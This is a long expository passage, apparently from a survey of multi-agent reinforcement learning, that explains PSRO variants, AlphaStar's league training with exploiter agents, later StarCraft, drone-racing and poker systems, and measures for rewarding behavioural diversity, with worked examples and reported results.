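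Anytime methods keep a population from getting worse but don't guarantee that it improves. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, point out that these methods still add only pure strategies, meaning ones that never randomise. If every equilibrium of a game mixes many pure strategies, the population has to contain many agents. Their method also adds a randomising policy each round, obtained by training a learner against the current best-responding opponent and averaging the learner's behaviour over time. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a single agent that played each move with equal probability would bring exploitability to 0. Finding the ideal agent to add is as hard as solving the game, but a rough approximation was enough to lower exploitability much faster than Anytime PSRO in several small games, including Leduc poker.

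### The gamescape

Exploitability stayed at 1 when paper joined rock, although the population had clearly gained something. Balduzzi and colleagues describe that gain geometrically. Each row of the payoff matrix lists one agent's results against every member of the population. The gamescape is the set of all mixtures of these rows, which is every list of average results a player could get by drawing agents from the population at random.

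For {rock}, the gamescape is a single point. For {rock, paper}, the rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0), and their mixtures form a line segment. With all three moves, it is a triangle with corners (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), and the equal mixture is (0, 0, 0). Adding a second copy of scissors changes the ratings of rock and paper but not the triangle's shape. In a transitive game, where results are differences in ratings, the gamescape is at most a line segment, however many agents there are.

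Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding a response that beats the population's equilibrium mixture always enlarges the gamescape. By definition, no agent in the population beats that mixture, so no mixture of those agents does either. A response that beats it must therefore have results that no mixture of the existing agents could reproduce. This means each successful round of PSRO enlarges the gamescape, even when exploitability doesn't change.

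To compare two populations, Balduzzi and colleagues define relative population performance. One player must choose an agent from population P and the other from population Q. If p and q are the equilibrium mixtures of that game, then

v(P, Q) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j u(P_i, Q_j).

If P = {rock, paper} and Q = {rock, paper, scissors}, P's best mixture is 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, Q's is 2/3 paper and 1/3 scissors, and v(P, Q) is −1/3. This is the 1/3 from the table with its sign reversed, because Q contains every strategy in the game. In a transitive game, the formula just compares the best agent in P with the best in Q.

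Enlarging a population's gamescape never worsens its performance by this measure. If every agent in P behaves like some mixture of agents in Q, then P cannot beat Q, and Q does at least as well as P against any third population.

Balduzzi and colleagues used the measure to compare training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and tries to outbid the other in most of them. PSRO did about equally well with Nash weights and equal weights, and both versions did much better than the final agent from self-play. But when the researchers treated all the agents from self-play as a population, that population slightly outperformed both. Much of the advantage in Blotto seems to have come from keeping the old agents rather than from how training opponents were chosen. In a second, continuous game of the same type, self-play still came last after this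 change, but by a smaller margin.

### When best responses run out

PSRO stops making progress once the population's mixtures include an equilibrium of the full game. No response can beat an equilibrium mixture, so step 3 can't produce an improvement, even if the game contains many other useful strategies.

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a game whose agents are points in a disc. Any three points spaced evenly around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and the further out they lie, the more decisively each beats the next. The centre draws with every agent, which makes it an equilibrium, and an equal mixture of any such trio is equivalent to the centre. So if PSRO finds a trio near the centre, whose members barely beat one another, it stalls there. A trio at the edge would win far more from an opponent that always played the same strategy. Relative population performance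 does not distinguish the two trios, because they draw when each plays its equilibrium.

An even simpler case is rock-paper-scissors with an extra move that always forces a draw. A population containing only that move has an exploitability of 0, and PSRO would stop there without discovering rock, paper or scissors.

That result is good for someone who only wants to avoid losing, but poor for someone who wants to beat weak opponents or use the population to train another agent, since an agent learns little from an opponent that draws every game. Adding a diversity bonus to the newcomer's reward is one way to keep the population growing.

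### Overfitting to a training partner

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how poorly agents play with partners they did not train with. They used laser tag, a game on a small grid in which two agents each see only part of the map and score a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In each run, two agents learned together, each treating the other as part of its environment. They repeated the run with different random seeds, then paired the first agent from one run with the second agent from another.

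If D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and O that of pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

R = (D − O) / D.

Agents that train together can score worse when paired with agents from other training runs, an effect Lanctot and colleagues call joint policy correlation. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44, while mixed pairs from runs that differed only in their seed scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, where each agent sees a smaller part of its surroundings, the loss was 71.7%.

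They then trained agents with a parallel approximation of PSRO that builds ten levels of policies at once.

| Laser tag map | Loss, agents trained side by side | Loss, PSRO-style mixture | Loss, PSRO-style top-level policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Pairs of these agents from the same run scored only slightly less than before on two maps, and more on the third. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, three levels cut the loss to 24.6% and five cut it to 15.6%. For anyone who wants a single final agent, the last column shows that one policy trained against a varied population kept much of the benefit, although the full mixture did better on two of the three maps.

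The loss almost vanished in two other games, one about gathering apples and one about reaching a destination, probably because the agents there had little need to react to each other. Pairing agents from separate runs is also a much milder test than pairing them with opponents trained to exploit them, and the measure adds up both agents' rewards, so it doesn't estimate exploitability.

Lanctot and colleagues measured exploitability in Leduc poker, where the results were less favourable to PSRO. PSRO and its parallel version improved faster at first than Heinrich and Silver's two-network form of fictitious self-play, but then levelled off, and fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that fictitious self-play learns a more accurate average for situations deep in the game, whereas PSRO only mixes whole policies before the game begins. However, the PSRO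 agents won more from a set of fixed opponents, so they had apparently traded some safety for the ability to take advantage of opponents' mistakes.

### What the method costs

Training best responses is the most obvious use of compute in PSRO. The algorithm repeats this training every round, and a new policy that starts from scratch has to relearn the basics of the game before it can learn anything specific to its opponents.

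The payoff matrix also grows quickly, since n players with K policies each produce K^n entries. In a symmetric two-player game, 100 agents make 4,950 different pairings. McAleer and colleagues played 3,000 games per pairing in their card-game experiments with Anytime PSRO. At that rate, filling the matrix for 100 agents would take almost 15 million games.

The parallel version that Lanctot and colleagues used for laser tag needs less time and memory. It fixes the number of levels in advance, trains them all at once, and estimates the mixture weights from ongoing games without storing the full matrix. But each level trains against slightly outdated copies of the others, which may be why this version levelled off earliest in two-player Leduc poker.

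### Choosing additions by their effect on the whole population

Each addition takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense to check whether it will help. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the population's own payoff matrix is not enough to tell. For any rule that computes the training mixture from that matrix alone, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. The matrix contains no information about undiscovered strategies, so one can always fill in the rest of the game to make the rule choose badly. In many of these games, a rule with access to the full payoffs would need only a handful of rounds.

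Global PSRO tests several candidate strategies before choosing which to add to the population. Each round, it takes one mixture of existing strategies from an ordinary PSRO rule, draws several more at random, and trains a candidate response to each. To save computation, a single neural network represents all the candidates, with the mixture as an extra input. For each candidate, the method then estimates population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of the population with that candidate added. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate and also adds the opponent it trained while making that estimate.

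The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards, a game in which both players bid cards simultaneously for a series of prizes. Every method had the same budget of game steps, and Global PSRO had to pay for its candidates and estimates out of that budget. After 153.6 million steps the estimated population exploitability was:

| Method | Estimated population exploitability |
|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
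| Best rival (one shared network for the whole population) | 0.132 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.191 |
| PSRO with Nash mixtures | 0.193 |

The estimates are noisy. Population exploitability cannot rise when a population gains agents, yet Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million. Its lead over plain PSRO is several times larger than that increase, and its lead over the best rival is about three times as large. At 19.2 million steps, Global PSRO was behind the same rival, with 0.305 against 0.244. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, plain PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

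Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using four smaller games. Performance dropped most when they chose among the candidates at random or trained only the candidate from the ordinary PSRO rule. A varied set of candidates therefore helped little without a way to pick the right one.

All these figures describe the population's mixture. As in fictitious play, its individual members may be far more exploitable.

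## League training and exploiter agents in AlphaStar

In PSRO, every new agent tries to score as well as possible against a mixture of the existing agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's league, in which a few main agents try to beat every agent while exploiter agents look for weaknesses in the others. An exploiter resembles the attackers that researchers trained against KataGo, but its target is still learning and can practise against the strategies the exploiter finds.

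DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise. The friends try strategies to expose the player's flaws, whether or not those strategies would work against anyone else.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings, train armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own forces. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. A game takes about ten minutes, and AlphaStar has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step. Units counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors, so plain self-play is prone to cycling.

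A second difficulty, according to DeepMind, is that some strategies improve quickly with practice, while others take a long time to become effective. An agent that simply learns from its results concentrates on the quick ones. The neglected strategies then look worse and worse by comparison, until the agent drops them. In self-play, it then no longer faces them, so it can forget how to defend against them.

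### Three kinds of agent

Twelve agents train at a time, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. All start from a network that imitates human players. Each agent periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league, where the copy remains available as an opponent. After 44 days of training, the league had produced almost 900 distinct players.

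The main agents are the ones that play once training ends. They spend 35% of their games on self-play against the current main agents of all three races. Another 50% are against past players of every kind, with a preference for difficult ones. The last 15% are against past main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters, or become self-play if there are no such opponents. A main agent adds a copy of itself to the league every 2 billion steps, which takes about 11 hours at the reported speed of 50,000 steps a second, and is never reset.

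A main exploiter plays only against main agents, normally the current ones. If it wins fewer than 20% of those games, it plays half of its games against their past versions so that it has something to learn from. It joins the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps (about a day), whichever comes first. It then always resets to the network trained to imitate humans and begins a new search.

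League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They train against all past players, and each adds a copy of itself to the league when it beats every one of those players in more than 70% of games or after 2 billion steps. Each time it adds a copy, a league exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset, so resets happen roughly once every two days. Main exploiters do not target league exploiters, so a league exploiter can use a strategy with obvious weaknesses.

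| Role | Agents | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the human-imitating start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% self-play, 50% prioritised past players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | main agents | over 70% wins against all three main agents, or 4 billion steps | every time |
| League exploiter | 6 | prioritised past players | over 70% wins against every player, or 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

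Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that the main agents handle badly. A frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league, the main agents lose to it, and the matchmaking gives them more games against it until they learn to defend against the attack. Meanwhile, the exploiter starts again from human-like play and looks for another weakness. The old copy stays in the league, so if the main agents later forget the defence, they will start losing to it again and get more practice.

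The exploiters differ from the main agents because they train against different opponents and are repeatedly reset. The scheme does not directly reward any agent for being different from the others.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play picks past opponents with equal probability, so an agent that has improved a lot spends most of its time beating opponents it already beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues replaced the equal probabilities with a rule they call prioritised fictitious self-play. If A is the learning agent, it meets the frozen player B with probability

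f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where x is A's win rate and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. An opponent that A always beats gets no games at all. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents at A's own level.

Suppose A beats three opponents 95%, 70% and 30% of the time, and p = 2. Under the first rule, their weights are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.7² = 0.49, which add up to 0.5825. Each opponent's share of the games is its weight divided by this total.

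| A's win rate | Share with equal probabilities | Share with (1 − x)² | Share with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.3% | 0.4% | 10.2% |
| 70% | 33.3% | 15.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 84.1% | 44.9% |

When an agent faces every opponent in the league with equal probability, it is trained to raise its average win rate, which can be high despite a glaring weakness. Suppose agent A plays against a league of 100 players. It beats 99 of them 90% of the time but beats the last one, an exploiter, only 10% of the time, so its average win rate is 89.2%. Learning to beat the exploiter 90% of the time would raise the average by just 0.8 percentage points, and A meets the exploiter in only 1% of its games, so training does little to fix the weakness.

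With (1 − x)², each of the 99 ordinary players has a weight of 0.01 and the exploiter has a weight of 0.81, so the exploiter gets 0.81/1.80, or 45%, of the games. If A learns to beat the exploiter as often as it beats the others, that share drops back to 1%.

As p increases, more and more of the games go to the opponent that A finds hardest. The rule then approaches max-min optimisation, which looks for the agent whose lowest win rate is as high as possible:

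maximise, over A, the minimum over B of P[A beats B].

Vinyals and colleagues consider this especially important in a highly non-transitive game, where maximising the average can produce a policy that is easy to exploit. But the minimum is taken only over players in the league. The rule makes a main agent train against a rare exploit once a player in the league has found it, and the exploiters are there to search for such exploits.

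Favouring the hardest opponents can also waste games, because an agent that loses every time learns little about how to improve. Main exploiters have this problem after each reset, when they face agents that have been training for weeks. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore choose among past versions using the weight x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of winning, which favours evenly matched opponents.

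### Human games as a source of strategies

An agent that started with random play would probably never discover most StarCraft strategies, whatever opponents it faced. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but only after the agent has learned to use them well, which requires thousands of suitable actions. Its first clumsy attempts lose games, so it learns to avoid aircraft.

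The league avoids this problem by starting from human play. The initial network learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players, then trained further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This imitation policy alone ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning could easily destroy the variety of human play, so the league uses two further methods to preserve it.

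AlphaStar's training penalises an agent at each step for departing from the imitation policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the agent's action probabilities and those of the imitation network. An agent can still abandon human habits, but only where this wins enough to outweigh the penalty.

The other method gives the main agents particular human strategies to follow. The network receives a summary of a randomly chosen human game. The summary contains the player's build order (the first 20 buildings and units, in sequence) and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The agent earns extra reward for matching it. For the build order, the reward depends on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the human built a gateway, an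 assimilator and a stargate, and the agent builds a gateway, an assimilator and a forge, the distance is 1. For the rest of the summary, the reward depends on the number of entries that differ. Each kind of reward is active 25% of the time.

Rewarding an agent for something other than winning can cause it to drift from that goal. AlphaStar's network receives the build order as an input, so it can learn to follow the order when one is provided and play freely otherwise. The main agents also trained without any summary, and they played their online matches that way. The penalty for departing from the imitation policy cannot be turned off by removing an input.

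Human data greatly improved AlphaStar's performance in tests. Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of the system by Elo, a chess-style rating, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603. The version trained without human data scored only 149, below the built-in "very easy" bot's 418. The imitation policy scored 936 before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from that starting point raised the rating only to 1,020. Adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and also adding the build orders raised it to 1,540.

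Another result suggests that variety was easy to lose. Letting the agent act twice as fast lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have refined its control of individual units instead of learning diverse strategies.

### How much the exploiters added

The same series of tests measured what each type of exploiter contributed.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance of the whole league |
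|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo column better measures how much the final agent gains, because it rates only the main agents. Relative population performance, which compares populations when each plays its equilibrium mixture, also counts the exploiters' own performance. A league could score higher on that measure just by containing more specialists, even if its main agents learned nothing from them.

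There is also some reason for caution about the Elo gains. The test opponents were 17 agents that followed fixed strategies, 20 early main agents from the full league and 20 early league exploiters. More than a third were therefore league exploiters, a kind of opponent that the highest-scoring league had trained against. The runs also used only one map, with Protoss on both sides, and lasted 10^10 steps, about a twentieth of what a main agent had in the full run.

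A second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose their opponents.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equal probabilities | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. Self-play had almost as high an Elo as the combined method but was much more forgetful, with an average lowest win rate below half. Training only against past versions prevented most of the forgetting but produced a considerably weaker agent. The combined method kept the fast learning of self-play without its forgetfulness.

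Prioritising hard opponents raised the Elo rating by 130 points but the worst win rate by only one percentage point, less than one might expect from the max-min argument. These runs had no exploiters, so there may have been few rare exploits that equal weighting would have undersampled. Vinyals and colleagues also report that prioritisation produced a stronger population and a less exploitable solution than equal weighting.

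### Cycles and fading exploiters

In the full league, newer versions of the main agents consistently beat older ones, almost as if StarCraft were a transitive game. The exploiters did not show this pattern. Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents.

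Part of this gap arises because more trios include an exploiter than consist only of main agents. A main agent that adds a copy every 11 hours adds about 95 in 44 days, so the three main agents probably account for around 285 of the nearly 900 players. Trios with an exploiter would then outnumber all-main-agent trios by about 30 to 1, but cycles with an exploiter outnumber all-main-agent cycles by 15,000 to 1. Cycles were therefore much rarer among the main agents even after allowing for their smaller numbers.

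As hoped, the exploiters supply the cyclic strategies, and the main agents learn to deal with them without cycling themselves. The league's equilibrium mixture also put most of its weight on recent players, which is further evidence against cycling. But these results all come from inside the league, which may lack the opponent that would complete a cycle.

The main exploiters' ratings fell as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could equally mean that the exploiters were no longer good enough to find the remaining weaknesses. Each exploiter had about a day to progress from human-like play to beating agents that had trained for weeks, and a copy of it joined the league at the deadline even if it had failed. An exploiter's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the main agents were robust, as with the unsuccessful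 attacks on chess and Go programs.

The main agents also improved against the 17 fixed-strategy agents, which were not part of the league. Their strategies included the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets beside the opponent's base at the start of the game. These matches were a fairer test of how the main agents handled unfamiliar play, although none of the 17 had trained specifically to beat them.

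### Online matches against people

The final agents played 30 games per race on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and won 61 of the 90. Their ratings put them above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that those matches did not test exploitation under repeated play. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts and the matchmaking system chose its opponents, so nobody could study it and prepare for a rematch. The team cut short an earlier round of matches because AlphaStar had lost its anonymity. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played a preliminary version, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

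Some opponents found AlphaStar's weaknesses without preparation. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found in the published recordings that Grandmaster players had beaten AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. AlphaStar rarely sent units to scout, so it often did not know what its opponent was doing. The weakness remained even though the main agents had trained for 44 days against hundreds of players in the league, and the cannon rush was one of the strategies used to check their robustness.

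### TStarBot-X

Few groups can afford a league of AlphaStar's size, and copying it on a smaller scale proved difficult. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe an attempt at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They began with a close copy of AlphaStar's league that played only Zerg against Zerg and processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several runs, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few types of unit.

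Han and colleagues put much of the blame on the resets. An AlphaStar exploiter could reset to the imitation policy and become competitive again within a day or two. On their hardware, the same amount of training would have taken more than ten days. Shorter training periods left the exploiters too weak to threaten a main agent that never reset, and the gap widened as training continued. Their imitation policy was also weaker, so each reset put an exploiter further behind.

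They therefore gave some exploiters better starting points. Specific exploiters start from one of six imitation policies, each trained further on human games with a particular unit or tactic. Adaptive evolutionary exploiters continue from an earlier exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, or from the imitation policy if there is no such exploiter. The main agent therefore keeps facing several kinds of attack at about the right level of difficulty. The final league trained for 57 days, with one main agent and eight exploiters that combined these ideas.

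In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units than those in the copied league, and the main agents became clearly stronger. Relative population performance for the whole league rose only slightly. Han and colleagues saw a large further improvement when they added a penalty that kept each agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier. That penalty is unrelated to variety, and the main agent also used hand-written rules about which units to build. It is therefore hard to say how much the exploiters contributed to the finished agent's 35 wins in 36 games against Master and Grandmaster players.

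Han and colleagues also examined AlphaStar's games against people. When its Zerg agent faced other Zerg players, it built only four types of fighting or support unit. A varied league evidently does not guarantee that the agent it produces will play in varied ways. Han and colleagues suggest that training across all three races, which their Zerg-only league could not do, may have helped keep AlphaStar's league diverse.

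### Exploiters with a goal

Another Tencent group had similar trouble when the exploiters in its smaller copy of AlphaStar gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent or the rest of the league. Huang and colleagues think that as the main agent improves, an exploiter becomes less likely to find a weakness by searching the whole space of strategies. In their system, ROA-Star, most exploiters therefore receive a specific human build order and keep it until their next reset.

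The build orders come from a set of 193. In 30% of resets, the exploiter starts from the current main agent and gets a build order that the main agent often wins with. It then has a whole training period to perfect that strategy. In 50% of resets, it starts from the imitation policy and gets a build order that the main agent follows poorly, which takes it towards neglected parts of the game. The remaining 20% of resets work as in the original AlphaStar, with no build order.

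Training an agent to follow an unfamiliar build order proved difficult because AlphaStar's edit-distance reward let it collect reward for the common units in a sequence while skipping the unusual ones that made the strategy work. For neglected build orders, ROA-Star stops giving this reward at the agent's first mistake and adds a training term that pushes the agent towards the item it missed. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on six such build orders. In games where the agent got every other item right, it also got the last one right 50% to 80% of the time with ROA-Star's method and never with AlphaStar's.

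ROA-Star also trains a network to predict what the opponent is building out of sight and rewards the agent for scouting that improves the prediction. Huang and colleagues compared main agents from several versions after five days of training, using each agent's lowest win rate against any of the others.

| Version | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With random build orders for the exploiters | 12% |
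| With prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With chosen build orders for the exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with prediction, scouting and chosen build orders | 50% |

Choosing build orders for the exploiters helped more than assigning them at random. Prediction and scouting alone helped almost as much as choosing build orders, and combining the two approaches did far better than either. Apparently an agent needs both to practise against a variety of opponents and to recognise which one it is facing, and in StarCraft that information is often hidden.

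After ten days, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every player from both leagues, while the AlphaStar copy won only 1% against its most difficult opponent. Their average win rates were much closer, at 84.1% and 70.2%. Both systems had the same computing resources, a fraction of what the original AlphaStar used, and played only Protoss on one map. The experience with TStarBot-X suggests that AlphaStar's resets work badly on a small scale, so the comparison may exaggerate ROA-Star's advantage over the original.

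Huang and colleagues then ran a kind of test that AlphaStar had not faced. Three professional players each played 20 games against the same agent, which had trained for 50 days. They could watch recordings between games, had a week's break halfway through, and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. The agent won 12–8 against one of them and tied 10–10 with the other two.

The researchers conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could keep beating the agent. The order of the results is less reassuring, because the agent took an early lead over all three players and its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Two of them drew level by the end, so they must have won most of the later games. Twenty games is also very little practice compared with the KataGo attackers' training.

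### Leagues for racing and poker

Later systems have kept the varied opponents but not AlphaStar's exploiters. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) trained small racing drones to fly against up to three others. The opponents were past versions of the learner 75% of the time, with recent versions chosen more often. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these ignored other drones and flew as fast as possible. The other 16 were versions of four drones that had learned together, taken from various stages of their training.

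The fixed pool made the learner faster and safer than fictitious self-play did. In simulated four-drone races, it averaged 4.96 seconds per lap, compared with 5.06 for fictitious self-play, and completed more of each race. It also performed better in crowds, although it completed only 56% of the race on average when eight copies flew together. Averaged over all group sizes, it crashed in 23.3% of cases, while drones trained alone crashed in 78%.

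The simulated races against mixed opponents somewhat favored the league-trained drone because the field included the same kinds of policy as its training pool. Real races against a human champion were a more independent check. The drone completed all five of its one-on-one races, and when three drones raced the champion together, they completed 91.67% of the course on average. Geles and colleagues tested whether the drone could avoid accidents among ordinary rivals. An opponent trained to make it crash would be a much harder test.

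*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses varied opponents for a different purpose, which is to train a poker agent that wins more from weak players than a safe equilibrium strategy would. The agent trains against a league of its best past versions, a wider collection of old versions, and hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises. It also keeps earlier hands against the same opponent in memory, so it can adjust to that opponent's style.

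In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.10 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand against the weak players in its training pool, while an agent trained only in the league won roughly 0.5. It did as well against 12 weak players it had never played, winning 1.16 per hand. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the same network, its winnings fell by about half against both groups. Much of the benefit therefore came from recognising the opponent, as in ROA-Star.

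The agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that exploiting weak players had not reduced its basic strength. This is a weak test of safety, because always playing rock also breaks even against the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, and it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. An agent that adapts to its opponent may also be vulnerable to one that plays badly for a while to mislead it. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the agent performs against opponents that adapt in turn.

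## Rewarding agents for differing from one another

AlphaStar's league got its variety without a diversity bonus. In the PSRO loop, such a bonus changes only what the new agent v tries to maximise:

Σ p_i u(v, w_i) + λ × Div(v).

The sum is v's average result against the population's mixture, and Div(v) measures how much v differs from the agents already in the population. This bonus has weight λ, and the method is plain PSRO when λ = 0.

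Most of the research has focused on choosing Div, the measure of how much agents differ. Two agents can act differently and get the same results, or act almost alike and get very different results.

### Effective diversity and rectified Nash response

Balduzzi and colleagues had no interest in agents that "lose in new and surprising ways". Their measure, effective diversity, counts only wins, and only among agents that the population's Nash mixture p actually uses:

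d = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j max(u(w_i, w_j), 0).

In rock-paper-scissors, each of the nine pairings has weight 1/9. Three are wins worth 1 and the others count as 0, so d = 1/3. If one agent beats all the others, the Nash mixture consists of that agent alone, which draws with itself, so d = 0. Adding a fourth agent to rock-paper-scissors that loses to the other three leaves d at 1/3, because the Nash mixture gives it no weight.

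Effective diversity also distinguishes the two trios in the disc game, which are equal by relative population performance. If the agents near the centre beat one another by 0.1, their d is about 0.03, compared with 1/3 for a trio at the edge whose members win by 1.

To increase effective diversity (d), Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant of PSRO called rectified Nash response. In each round, every agent in the Nash mixture gets a successor, which trains only against members of the mixture that the original agent beats or draws with. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the successor to an agent that plays rock would train against rock and scissors but not paper.

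The reason for ignoring weaknesses is geometric. Suppose rock, paper and scissors each train against the opponent that beats them. Rock learns to play a little scissors, paper a little rock, and scissors a little paper. If each plays its new move a tenth of the time, every win in the trio shrinks from 1 to 0.73, and d falls from 0.33 to 0.24. The gamescape, which is the set of results that mixtures of the population can produce, contracts towards the centre. Training each agent against the opponent it already beats pushes the gamescape's corners outwards.

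An agent becomes less exploitable when it trains on its weaknesses. The new rock player has an exploitability of 0.8, down from 1. An agent that will play alone needs this training, but it reduces variety in a population meant to supply opponents. This may explain a conflict that Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*. AlphaStar's developers found it more important to overcome weaknesses than to amplify strengths, but they needed main agents that could play alone.

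Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash response on Colonel Blotto and on Differentiable Lotto, a continuous game in which players place servers to attract nearby customers. Rectified Nash response beat self-play and PSRO with Nash or equal weights over a wide range of training budgets. In Lotto, it was the only method whose gamescape grew in every round. But the comparison used relative population performance, and they did not report exploitability.

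They noted that the method can fail if every agent has a unique flaw, because the population can then fill up with specialists that each exploit a single opponent.

Perez Nieves and colleagues describe a simpler failure. They add a fourth move, X, to rock-paper-scissors, which beats each of the other three by 0.4 and is therefore the equilibrium. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, rock's successor trains against rock and scissors. Rock averages 0.5 against those two and X only 0.4, so the successor stays with rock. The successors of paper and scissors keep their moves for the same reason, and the method never finds X. Plain PSRO trains against all three moves together, where X averages 0.4 and the others average 0, so it finds X at once.

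### The determinantal measure

Perez Nieves and colleagues' own measure uses each agent's whole row of the payoff matrix M, including its losses. It starts from the matrix L = MMᵀ. To get the entry for two agents, one multiplies their results against each opponent and adds up the products. The entry is large if the two sets of results follow the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The measure is

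Div = Tr(I − (L + I)^−1),

where I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal.

The formula comes from determinantal point processes, which physicists first used to describe particles that repel one another. Here, such a process draws a random subset of the agents. The chance of drawing a subset is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that covers its agents, which is small when the subset contains similar agents. Div is the average number of agents drawn.

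In a two-agent example, each agent's row has length 1, meaning that the squares of its results add up to 1. If the agents are identical, all four entries of L are 1. The determinant is 1 for the empty subset, 1 for each agent alone and 0 for the pair. The lottery therefore draws no agents a third of the time and one agent otherwise, so Div = 2/3. If the agents are unrelated, L has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All four subsets then have a determinant of 1, so Div = (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. Since Div is 1/2 for one agent alone, adding a copy raises it by 1/6 and adding an unrelated agent raises it by 1/2.

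A near-copy also adds little. If the entry for the two agents is 0.9, Div is about 0.75. The rank of M is a cruder measure. It counts independent rows, so it would count the second agent in full however slightly it differed. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of two players who are different but hardly diverse. One plays rock 99% of the time and the other 98%, and both play scissors the rest of the time.

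In the game with the extra move X, the population of rock, paper and scissors has a Div of 1.5. Adding a second copy of any of the three raises it to 1.67, while adding X instead raises it to 2.15, so the measure favours the move that rectified Nash response misses.

However, the formula does not distinguish good results from bad ones. Changing the sign of every entry in M leaves L the same, so a move that lost to the other three by 0.4 would also score 2.15. The dud, which loses to them by 1, scores 3. Only the game-result term in the objective discourages the new agent from becoming a dud.

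The formula does at least reward a repeated failure much less. The first bad strategy added 1.5 to the score, but a second adds only 0.2. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested this in a random game with 150 strategies, 25 of them especially bad. A simpler measure based on the overall size of the payoffs kept adding bad strategies. The determinantal measure would add at most one, because the others then no longer counted as diverse.

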